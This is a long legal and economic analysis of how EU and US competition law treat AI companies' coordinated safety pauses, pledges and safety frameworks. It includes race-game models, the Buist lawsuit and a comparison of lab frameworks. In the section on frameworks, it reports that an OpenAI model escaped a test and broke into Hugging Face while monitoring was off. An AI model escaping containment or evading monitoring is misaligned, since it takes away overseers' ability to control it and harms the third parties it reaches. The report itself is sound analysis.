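Article 101 applies to what companies agree, so an assessor has to separate proposals for agreements between companies from proposals for legislation.

| Proposal | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Tools for a slowdown | Request for US government support |
| Amodei, September | Outside evaluators inside each company | Anthropic's own commitment, which he wants governments to require of others |
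| Amodei, September | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Coordination between companies, with government support |
| Amodei, November | Risk assessments, testing, outside evaluators, a waiting period and capability thresholds | Law |
| Anthropic, November | A 14-day wait and a delay in training its next model | Its own decision, as an experiment |
| OpenAI, November | Capability limits, with safeguards before each step up | Shared standards, perhaps by agreement |

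The employees' letter, which had 1,324 signatories according to Willison (2026), calls for tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" but contains no restriction itself. Nolan describes this as a precaution in case a slowdown becomes necessary. The letter is evidence that many people in the industry think such tools are missing, but it does not show that a contract should supply them.

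The September proposal for common limits is the closest to the contract being compared here. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

OpenAI's proposal is harder to classify. Kaplan understands Pachocki to mean that companies could each adopt common limits separately, whereas Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on them. Separate adoption may fall outside Article 101(1), but probably not if the companies first settled the limits together. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman described to his employees three proposals that the industry had discussed.

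If EU or national law left every company no choice but to wait, the companies would not breach Article 101 by waiting. An American waiver would help much less. In the *Wood Pulp* case (1988), US exporters relied on an American statute that exempted their export association from antitrust law. The EU's Court of Justice held that the statute allowed the association but did not require it, so the exporters could have obeyed both American and EU law. The Court would likely apply the same reasoning to AI companies with an American waiver for safety talks.

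Amodei's proposed law is also not an alternative the companies could choose themselves, because only a legislature can pass it. Until one does, an assessor has to compare a contract with what the companies can do on their own.

### Five benefits to match

The proposed agreements would provide five benefits: disclosure, shared warning of threats, minimum safeguards, restraint while rivals could advance, and verification. An assessor must test each one separately because every restriction in a contract must be indispensable. If the companies already warn one another of threats voluntarily, a contractual duty to do so is unnecessary, even if the clause on restraint is indispensable.

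Disclosure lets people outside a company see how capable its models are and how it develops them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* contains figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record even though it gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Both companies disclosed this information without needing a contract, but each chose what to reveal. To match this benefit, an alternative has to produce figures that outsiders can compare between companies and over time, including figures that embarrass the company.

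Speed matters most for shared warnings. If one company finds that its agents can escape from a common type of test environment, the others need the technical details before their own agents do the same. The public needs those details much less, and publishing them could help attackers. Felstead notes that sharing incidents and near misses prevents repeated mistakes. Sharing warnings doesn't require anyone to delay a product, so this should be the easiest benefit to match without a restriction. An assessor can measure it by how long other companies take to receive a warning and act on it.

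The benefit of minimum safeguards depends on the least careful company, so if four out of five companies meet the standard, the public gets much less than 80% of the protection. An alternative to a binding agreement must therefore get the fifth company to meet the standard too, unless that company would also have refused to sign the agreement. In that case, the agreement has no advantage on this point.

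A company that exercises restraint gives something up while its rivals can move ahead. Anthropic did this when it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Parekh adds that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff had already moved from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and that over 100 more were following. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is good evidence that a leading company can bear a delay of several weeks on its own.

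Anthropic's 14-day wait is weaker evidence about longer delays. It is only 16–23% of the 60 to 90 days that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends. The gap could reflect how much longer a company would wait only if its rivals did too, but Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it. It has not tried 60 days, and a competition authority as cautious as the Dutch one might tell it to do so before signing any agreement. Amodei estimates that US companies' lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, so a joint delay longer than that lead would probably protect the public little unless Chinese developers joined.

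Verification lets each company find out whether its rivals are keeping their commitments, and Amodei regards outside evaluators as the key step toward it. In an early example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers outside Anthropic therefore have to trust METR's judgment. The redactions are partly helpful under competition law, since they keep one company's methods from its rivals. To match a binding agreement, an alternative has to tell rivals reliably whether a company is complying, which it can do without showing them the evidence.

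### A two-company game

A simple game shows why restraint is the hardest of these benefits to obtain voluntarily. Companies A and B each decide whether to release a model or hold it back. The numbers stand for everything each company values, including profit and its own concern for safety.

| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A releases** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

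If B holds, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding. Releasing is better by 1 in both cases, and B faces the same choice. Both companies therefore release and get 1 each, although they would prefer the 3 each would get if both held.

Now suppose that whoever releases loses c. Releasing is then worth 4 − c to A if B holds and 1 − c if B releases. Holding is better in the first case if 3 > 4 − c and in the second if 0 > 1 − c, so A does better by holding in both cases when c > 1. If c < 1, A still does better by releasing.

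A contractual penalty could supply this cost, but so could a regulator's fine, lost customers or damages for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as denying that liability alone is enough to ensure safety. Yet Amodei thinks reputation is powerful. He asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the game, a reward for holding has the same effect as an equal cost of releasing. The companies therefore need a contract only if the other pressures add up to less than 1. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that these pressures may already be enough for short delays.

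A pledge can also lapse once a rival releases, so that a company loses c only if it releases while the other holds. If c is above 1, A still does better by holding when B holds. But if B releases, A can follow without losing c and get 1 instead of 0. "All hold" and "all release" are then both stable, since neither company gains by changing its choice alone. The outcome depends largely on what they expect of each other. If A believes that B will hold with probability q, holding is worth 3q and releasing is worth (4 − c)q + (1 − q), so A should hold if q is greater than 1/c. A must therefore think B more likely than not to hold if c = 2, and be more than 80% sure of it if c = 1.25.

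The chance of detection also matters, even when the pledge does not lapse. With a penalty of c = 2 and a 0.4 chance of detecting a breach, the expected penalty is 0.8 and the pledge fails. With a 0.6 chance, the expected penalty is 1.2 and the pledge succeeds. If the companies could not improve detection beyond 0.4, they would have to raise the penalty above 2.5 or forbid something easier to detect. For example, if nobody could tell whether a company was using its new model for research during a waiting period, they might ban training the model altogether. Better verification can replace a harsher restriction by making the narrower rule enforceable. Verification adds less when the breach is public anyway, such as releasing a model, though outsiders may still need help to tell whether the model's safeguards work.

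The game covers a single choice, but AI companies face a similar one with every new model. Suppose that each company values the next round at a fraction d of the present one, and that a single release ends all future restraint. Holding every time is worth 3/(1 − d), and releasing now is worth 4 + d/(1 − d), so holding is better if d is greater than one third. Companies that care enough about later rounds can therefore restrain themselves without any penalty. This is one of the better arguments for voluntary measures, but it fails if one release can put a company permanently ahead, which is a common fear about recursive self-improvement.

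This doesn't prove that holding is good for the public. If "hold" meant keeping prices high and "release" meant undercutting, the same numbers would describe a cartel, and the aim of competition law would be for both companies to end up with 1. The safety agreement differs because a release may harm people other than the two companies, but the companies need separate evidence of that harm.

### Published models of AI races

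Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, replaced the choice between holding and releasing with a sliding scale. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster, which would leave everyone with 0. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 minus their "enmity", which measures how much they mind losing.

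With two teams that know each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader chose a higher level, the other team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. A lead of 0.3 with enmity of 1 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. Halving enmity raises the safety level to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40%.

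Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Felstead cites the point about enmity as a reason for AI companies to collaborate. But Armstrong and colleagues also find that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. Disclosing capabilities may therefore add to the danger, because a company that learns from a rival's loss curve that it is only slightly behind may cut corners to catch up. The model is little help in judging verification, since it does not let teams observe and respond to one another's safeguards.

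*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues, 2020) assumes that developers copy successful strategies instead of calculating the best one. Unsafe developers move s times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability p. In a short race for a large prize, developers as a group do better by acting safely if p is greater than 1 − 1/s, yet unsafe behavior still spreads if p is less than 1 − 1/(3s). If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, unsafe behavior spreads against the group's interest when p is between 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the group also does better if developers take the risk, and sanctions make it worse off.

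Those percentages are based only on the developers' losses. If a disaster also harmed the public, safety would be worthwhile at much lower risks. The model also leaves out the opposite error of waiting too long, which Choi and colleagues include in theirs.

Han, Lenaerts, Santos and colleagues (2022) studied pledges in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In their model, developers could choose whether to join an agreement to act safely, and either their peers or a government punished those who joined and broke it. Punishing all risk-taking had bad results when the risk was worth taking, but punishing only broken pledges worked well in every short race they examined.

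Commitments in the model are voluntary only in that developers choose whether to join. Developers that join and then break their commitments are punished. The commitments are therefore equivalent to a binding agreement between AI companies, unlike a policy that a company can rewrite, even though the title seems to favor voluntary measures over binding ones. Using the result to argue for non-binding commitments would require showing that another penalty for breaking a pledge, such as damage to reputation, is about as severe. Punishment by peers would also be hard to defend under competition law, because rivals would be agreeing to penalize a company for developing its products too quickly.

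## When a non-binding commitment itself restricts competition

A voluntary pledge can serve as a less restrictive alternative only if it restricts competition less than the contract it would replace. Article 101(1) applies whether or not a court could enforce the promise, so calling the pledge "non-binding" does not show that it is less restrictive. Members of a price cartel cannot sue one another for breach either, because Article 101(2) makes prohibited agreements void, and they have always relied on trust and the fear of retaliation instead.

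An assessor has to ask whether the companies coordinated, and then whether the coordination restricted competition. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), the existence of an agreement does not in itself show a restriction. Five AI companies that promise one another to publish their test procedures have an agreement, but they can still compete on almost everything. Customers may wait months for a better model if the companies merely tell one another that they would rather not release anything before spring, even though none of them has promised anything.

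### Informal understandings and recommendations under EU law

In *ACF Chemiefarma* (1970), quinine makers had a written cartel for exports outside the common market and "gentlemen's agreements" that extended it to sales inside. The Court of Justice held that the prohibition covered these informal agreements because they faithfully expressed what the companies jointly intended. In *Commission v Volkswagen* (2006), it held that even an apparently unilateral act can be an agreement if it expresses a "concurrence of wills" between at least two parties, whatever its form. The Commission lost because it had not proved that Volkswagen's German dealers had accepted the company's calls to limit discounts. One company's appeal to others is therefore an agreement only if at least one of them accepts it.

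Companies can accept an agreement well before they sign it. The washing-machine manufacturers felt bound by the spirit of their agreement while they were still negotiating it, and according to recital 23 of the decision, several had already cut or stopped production in the classes they were going to phase out. The European Commission concluded in recital 27 that by applying some of the clauses together before signing, the manufacturers had already made an agreement, or at least engaged in a concerted practice.

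AI companies negotiating a pause could end up in the same position. If company A moves its June release to September to match the draft agreement, and company B does the same, they have a restriction to justify even if the talks collapse in August. The manufacturers applied for an exemption, but AI companies cannot, so they would have to either show that they met all four conditions from the first day of informal restraint or keep their release plans separate from the talks.

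The prohibition can also apply to a trade association's non-binding recommendations. In *Verband der Sachversicherer* (1987), an association of German property insurers had recommended higher premiums for industrial fire insurance and called the recommendation non-binding. The Court nonetheless treated it as a decision by an association because it reflected the association's resolve to coordinate its members' conduct. Four years earlier, in *IAZ*, the Court had held that a non-binding recommendation can breach the prohibition if members' compliance with it has an appreciable influence on competition.

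The Frontier Model Forum would probably count as an association for this purpose. If it recommended a method for testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and every member followed it, competition would hardly suffer. A recommendation to wait 60 days before using a new model for AI research would be far riskier, even if it were labelled "voluntary guidance".

### Concerted practices and public signals under EU law

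Companies can also break the rule without reaching any understanding. The leading authority is *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), in which Dutch mobile operators had met once, in June 2001, and discussed cutting the commissions they paid to dealers. The Court held that a single meeting can be enough for a concerted practice. A concerted practice also requires later market conduct that results from the contact, but the Court presumes that a company that stays active on the market takes account of what it heard from its rivals.

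That presumption covers companies that only listen. According to the Commission, a company can escape it by publicly distancing itself or by reporting the contact to the authorities. Suppose a manager at a meeting on shared threats mentions that her company's next model will be ready in March. If a rival's representative says nothing and goes back to planning his own release, the presumption applies to his company. He should object at once and, if she continues, leave and have the minutes record why.

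Public statements are harder to judge, since customers and voters have good reasons to want them. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), producers had announced their prices to customers every quarter, often at the same level and almost at the same time. The Court held that the announcements did not in themselves breach the prohibition, because they did not reduce each producer's uncertainty about what its rivals would do. Similar prices prove coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation for them.

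The Commission's 2023 guidelines are stricter about public announcements, which may be part of a concerted practice if they signal future intentions to rivals or give them a focal point for coordination. The Commission is more suspicious of an announcement that does not commit the company to its customers, because customers cannot rely on it while competitors can still learn from it. Its example is *Container Shipping* (2016), in which shipping lines published price increases that they intended to make but had not committed to. The case ended without a finding of infringement after the lines promised, among other things, to treat the prices they announced as binding maximums.

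A firm promise to customers or the public can be safer under competition law than a vague statement of intent, as long as the company makes the promise alone and does not make it depend on its rivals.

### Four AI examples, from the lowest risk to the highest

A company that publishes its own safety policy runs little risk of restricting competition. For example, company A announces that it will not release a model that can break into well-defended networks until outside testers have failed to get around its safeguards. A has decided this alone, and the policy is useful information for customers and the public. If company B publishes a similar policy three months later, there is an innocent explanation, since B faces the same dangers and can read A's website.

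The risk to competition rises when companies disclose details that rivals need more than the public does. The Commission advises companies to check that a disclosure has a legitimate purpose and is no more detailed than that purpose requires. Company A can publish its test without adding that the test will delay its next model from June to September. The Commission also warns that in markets with few competitors and high barriers to entry, companies that continuously publish information of no apparent benefit to consumers, such as research costs, may be using it to coordinate. Frontier AI is such a market. Test results have an obvious public use, but an AI company would find it harder to justify publishing a monthly breakdown of its research budget.

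Announcing that a company will pause if others do is legally riskier than announcing an unconditional pause, although it sounds more modest. The Commission tells companies to avoid announcing strategic steps that depend on what their competitors do. It says it will treat a public disclosure as a restriction by object if the disclosure has no clear benefit for customers and signals how the company will react to its rivals' conduct. Anthropic's statement about slowing down if its rivals verifiably do so comes close to this description.

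The statement alone cannot infringe Article 101(1), because somebody has to accept it or act on it. Anthropic could also argue that it was speaking to governments, and that courts interpret the category of restrictions by object strictly. No authority has experience with AI pauses, although the Commission says the novelty of an agreement does not prevent it from finding a restriction by object.

The safety benefit and the legal risk of a conditional pledge have the same source. In the two-company game with a pledge that lapses when a rival releases, A holds back only if it is confident enough that B will too. The pledge works by raising that confidence, and competition law can prohibit companies from removing this sort of uncertainty. A company can lower the risk by tying its pause to something other than its rivals' conduct, such as an evaluator's finding or the completion of a safeguard,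 but the pause then does less to persuade rivals to wait.

When rivals announce matching promises within a day, the risk depends mainly on what they promise and whether they talked beforehand. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, but that measure does not in itself delay any product. If the two had announced on consecutive days that they would release nothing before March, the second announcement would look like acceptance of an offer. They could still rely on *Wood Pulp* if each could show an independent reason for its decision, but the case would help them much less if they had discussed the subject privately the week before.

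A British case suggests how an authority might treat the timing of companies' public statements. Advocacy groups complained to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that makers of branded drugs might have coordinated statements making their UK investment conditional on an acceptable outcome to negotiations over what the National Health Service pays for their products. According to Wilson Sonsini's *European Antitrust Bimonthly Bulletin* (2025), the authority replied in October 2025 that it had found no direct evidence of collusion and that the timing and content of the statements alone gave no grounds to infer it. It did not open a formal investigation.

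This offers AI companies only limited reassurance. The authority applies UK law, which no longer automatically follows EU court rulings, and a decision not to investigate does not establish that the conduct was lawful. The drug companies had also made their investment depend on the government's decision, whereas a conditional AI pause depends on what competitors do. The same bulletin reports that in September 2025 the Italian authority fined six oil companies more than €936 million for coordinating the value of the biofuel component in motor fuel, partly, it alleged, through publications in an industry daily.

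Matching promises do not become lawful just because a government invited them. In *French Beef* (2006), farmers' and slaughterers' federations had agreed on minimum cattle prices during the BSE crisis, and argued that the French agriculture minister had pushed them to do it. The EU's General Court held that the prohibition still applied to their agreement. The same reasoning would apply to companies that make pledges at an international summit, although a pledge to test for dangerous capabilities restricts competition far less than a minimum price does.

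**Rivals privately agree on release dates.** Suppose the heads of three AI companies agree over dinner that none of them will release its next model before September. They sign nothing and expect no penalty for breach. The agreement still limits output and is a restriction by object, even though each company is free to change its mind. If only one of them gives a date, the others are still at risk of liability unless they distance themselves. The companies could invoke Article 101(3), but the restriction would be much the same as a written release ban and harder to defend, because no outsider could check what the agreement covered or whether it went further than safety required.

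A policy that each company really adopts alone is thus an alternative to a binding agreement, but the private dinner is not. Conditional and matching pledges must be shown to qualify case by case, and companies should assess them as carefully as they would a contract.

### The 2026 subscriber lawsuit under US law

The September lawsuit against Anthropic and three other AI companies, *Buist v. Anthropic*, concerns only American law. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that it contains a single claim under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The plaintiffs argue that an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly restrains output and quality. They want triple damages and an order stopping the conduct.

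The plaintiffs describe an agreement reached partly in public, on social media. Amodei published his essay on the morning of September 12. Within about an hour Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, had written "Dario is right". Altman then agreed on the need to pace the frontier and committed OpenAI to the plan's first step, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward. The plaintiffs also allege that company representatives had met regularly in a private working group since July, and that on September 15 OpenAI's policy chief confirmed several weeks of joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

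When Amodei requested a waiver, Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Stan explains that the plaintiffs also treat the request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without a waiver as proof of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, companies will have a reason not to ask for permission in public, which would make it harder for others to know what they are planning.

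The claim is weakest on harm. The plaintiffs say that subscribers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would under competition. But they concede that the effect has not yet appeared in any product, since the alleged agreement dates from September and development takes months. They would have to prove how good the models would otherwise have been, which nobody in the industry forecasts reliably.

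The plaintiffs may also struggle to show what the companies agreed to do. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Twombly* (2007), a complaint needs facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and parallel conduct alone is not enough. Public replies of "I agree" go beyond parallel conduct, but agreeing with an essay is different from agreeing to delay a model. OpenAI adopted the step of admitting evaluators. SpaceXAI can answer the complaint most easily, because Musk's three words contain no commitment and the alleged private joint work involved the other three companies. According to Stan, the complaint cites no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. The allegation about the working group is probably the most important because evidence about the group's discussions could fill that gap.

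The plaintiffs accept much of what defenders of voluntary measures want. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they object to the "shortcut" of collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down on its own for safety. They also do not object to the companies lobbying for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They distinguish individual from joint restraint much as EU law does.

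By October 3 the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had responded. OpenAI's response was due on October 14 and the others' on October 15. The court had not certified a class of subscribers, and it scheduled the first case conference for December 23.

In Europe the lack of visible harm would protect the companies less. If the Commission proved that they had agreed to delay models, it could treat the agreement as a restriction by object without waiting for its effects. European subscribers suing for damages would still have to prove their loss.

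### What US antitrust experts want

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether American law needs special rules for AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. It published a selection of answers in *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026) without naming the respondents or reporting how many held each view. By its account, most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies.

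Some thought the existing rules were enough, and one of them suggested that a standard-setting organization could deal with safety concerns within current law. Someone else wanted regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers have already shown that their incentives do not keep the public safe.

Respondents who favored guidance pointed to business review letters, in which the US Department of Justice states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One asked for prompt replies and warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that today's agencies would give guidance well. At least one respondent was willing to consider both guidance and an exemption for explicit coordination, fearing a slippery slope without either.

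The sharpest disagreement was over whether agencies should consider safety at all. One expert objected to letting them weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, and cited the US Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. This precedent would count against an AI company that defended a joint pause by saying that competition makes everyone release too early.

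The objection has less force in the EU, where Article 101(3) expressly allows companies to defend a restriction by its benefits.

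## Testing companies' own safety frameworks

A safety framework that a company writes alone restricts competition less than any other voluntary measure, so it is probably the first alternative a court would compare with a binding agreement. Frameworks are also common enough to be a realistic alternative, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that had published one by 2025. Companies have now had frameworks for three years, long enough to show what they do when a model reaches one of their thresholds and how often they rewrite the rules beforehand.

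### From a dangerous capability to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) first identifies capabilities that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must be plausible, measurable, beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three capabilities currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons work, cyberattacks, and the improvement of AI itself.

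OpenAI sets two thresholds for each capability. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches the High threshold if it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and exploit them without human help. Staff test models during development and before release, and try to draw out everything a model can do, because a badly prompted model may look harmless.

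A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release, and security controls against theft. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI had not specified these when it published the framework, so it promised to "halt further development" of any Critical model until it did. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. A board committee oversees both. The company publishes its conclusions when it releases the model.

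An error at an early step of a safety framework undoes the later steps. When an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the monitoring that might have caught it was not running. OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A binding agreement that relied on each company's own tests would have failed in the same way.

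### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned models in sensitive positions, one for automated research | High and Critical, for three capabilities | Critical capability levels, plus a new kind of level added in 2026 |
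| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by an internal group | The company's own governance bodies |
| Outside review | Compulsory for heavily redacted reports on models past the research threshold, or if Anthropic's trust requests it | When OpenAI thinks a model warrants it | Where required or appropriate |
| Changes to the text | Board approves, after consulting the trust | Internal group can recommend updates | Company revises; four versions since May 2024 |

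The thresholds are hard to compare even where they concern the same danger. Anthropic reaches its research threshold if AI capabilities are improving, or look set to improve, at twice the pace they would without AI's help. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires either a superhuman AI researcher or about five times the pace of 2024, sustained for several months. If better algorithms and more computing power together make training nine times as effective in a normal year, as in Anthropic's own illustration, the yearly gain would be 81 times (9²) at double the pace and about 59,000 times (9⁵) at five times the pace. OpenAI could therefore be improving its models at three or four times the normal pace, well above Anthropic's threshold, without reaching its own Critical one. A binding agreement could give all companies the same threshold.

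All three companies leave the release decision to their own people. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company accountable, must also approve the decision if executives rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a Substack analysis, describes Google DeepMind's new governance section as thin and its external accountability as limited.

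Anthropic's rules on outside review are the most detailed. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, they receive a nearly unredacted risk report, and they may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. But these rules apply only to reviews the policy requires. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, was subject to Anthropic's right to redact or veto it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A rival deciding whether to hold back a model would still have reason to discount a review that the reviewed company could have stopped.

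Anthropic can also change its policy without advance notice, because it only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, and customers or competitors who relied on the old version have no say in the change.

### How the texts have changed

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original 2023 framework, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

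Some of the next changes were small but well timed for the company. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its next security level, ASL-3, to withstand sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level. Anthropic said the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from the few employees who might steal the model, and it did not mention competitors. Its reason may well be right, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether the company soundly corrected the standard or lowered it to fit a finished model.

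Google DeepMind and OpenAI both added wording about competitors in 2025. In the February version of its framework, Google DeepMind presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because they would protect society only if everybody did.

OpenAI's clause followed in April 2025. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news report from that month, linked the clause to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly.

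The clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows this only if the company first confirms that the risk has changed, judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to that risk, announces the adjustment, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

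The last condition sets a minimum level of safeguards, but the least careful company determines that minimum. If five companies adopted the same clause and one released a model with almost no safeguards, the other four could each reduce theirs to just above that level, provided they judged that this added little to the overall risk.

Anthropic went further on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of its safety framework ended the company's unconditional commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations. It explicitly attributes this to competition, writing that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

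Companies defending a binding agreement could cite this as evidence of first-mover disadvantage, because it is a formal policy, adopted at the time of the decision, in which a leading company explains why it will not promise to act alone. But Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen", and it gave up the commitment because of a forecast rather than an actual loss of customers.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with two narrower promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the research threshold:

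- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

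Neither promise covers the problem a binding agreement is supposed to solve, in which Anthropic has no clear lead and one rival is careless. The first will also rarely apply, because the leading US companies are so close together. However, Anthropic promises that, whatever its rivals do, it will keep safeguards at least as strong as its present ones for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons.

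*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, notes that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this account, the old promise was weaker than many readers thought. That is a fair defense of Anthropic's honesty, but it also means that the framework never bound the company as a contract would.

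Revisions have also strengthened the frameworks. In April 2026 Anthropic's trust gained the power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and since July the company has had to disclose when it redacts a public risk report. The July revision also loosened internal disclosure, since Anthropic now has to show the full report to only 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Google DeepMind raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. OpenAI's 2025 rewrite gave prominence to the risk of models misbehaving inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, calls this much better than the old version's single sentence on alignment, but finds the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate. It concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", since the sections on safeguards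 do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

### Alleged breaches

In a review of its safety policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some test tasks without clear authority, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and not designed one set of tests to show the required safety margin. It judged the risk minimal in every case. It responded to the late testing by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, so a similar delay would no longer be a breach.

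In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the more serious allegation that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company was treating as High in cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework requires. OpenAI replied that the requirement applies only to models that can also act autonomously for long periods, and that it had no evidence this one could. The framework supports either reading. It lists the safeguards for any High cyber model in large-scale internal use, but it describes the danger in terms of models that also have long-range autonomy. A court could settle such a dispute over a contract, but a company decides for itself what its own framework means.

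The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the newspaper is right, this would show that OpenAI had less capacity to apply its framework, not that it had broken the framework.

Clear violations are therefore few and mostly minor. This offers limited reassurance, because companies can reinterpret or rewrite their rules instead of breaking them.

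### Two thresholds reached in 2026

The best evidence comes from two cases in which a company concluded that it had reached one of its highest thresholds.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also introduced monitoring that checks every token (a small unit of text that a model processes) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger protections, as its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

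The framework changed OpenAI's behavior. The company disclosed an unwelcome finding, slowed down and paid for new safeguards, although no contract obliged its rivals to do the same. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed, so a training run limited only by computing power would take 120 days instead of 100. Companies would need figures like this to prove first-mover disadvantage, and this one measures a cost that OpenAI bore alone.

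But only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release, and OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough. It was also rewriting the framework while applying it. The case shows that a framework can produce a pause of a few weeks, but it reveals little about what OpenAI would have done if the safeguards had taken six months and a rival had been about to release.

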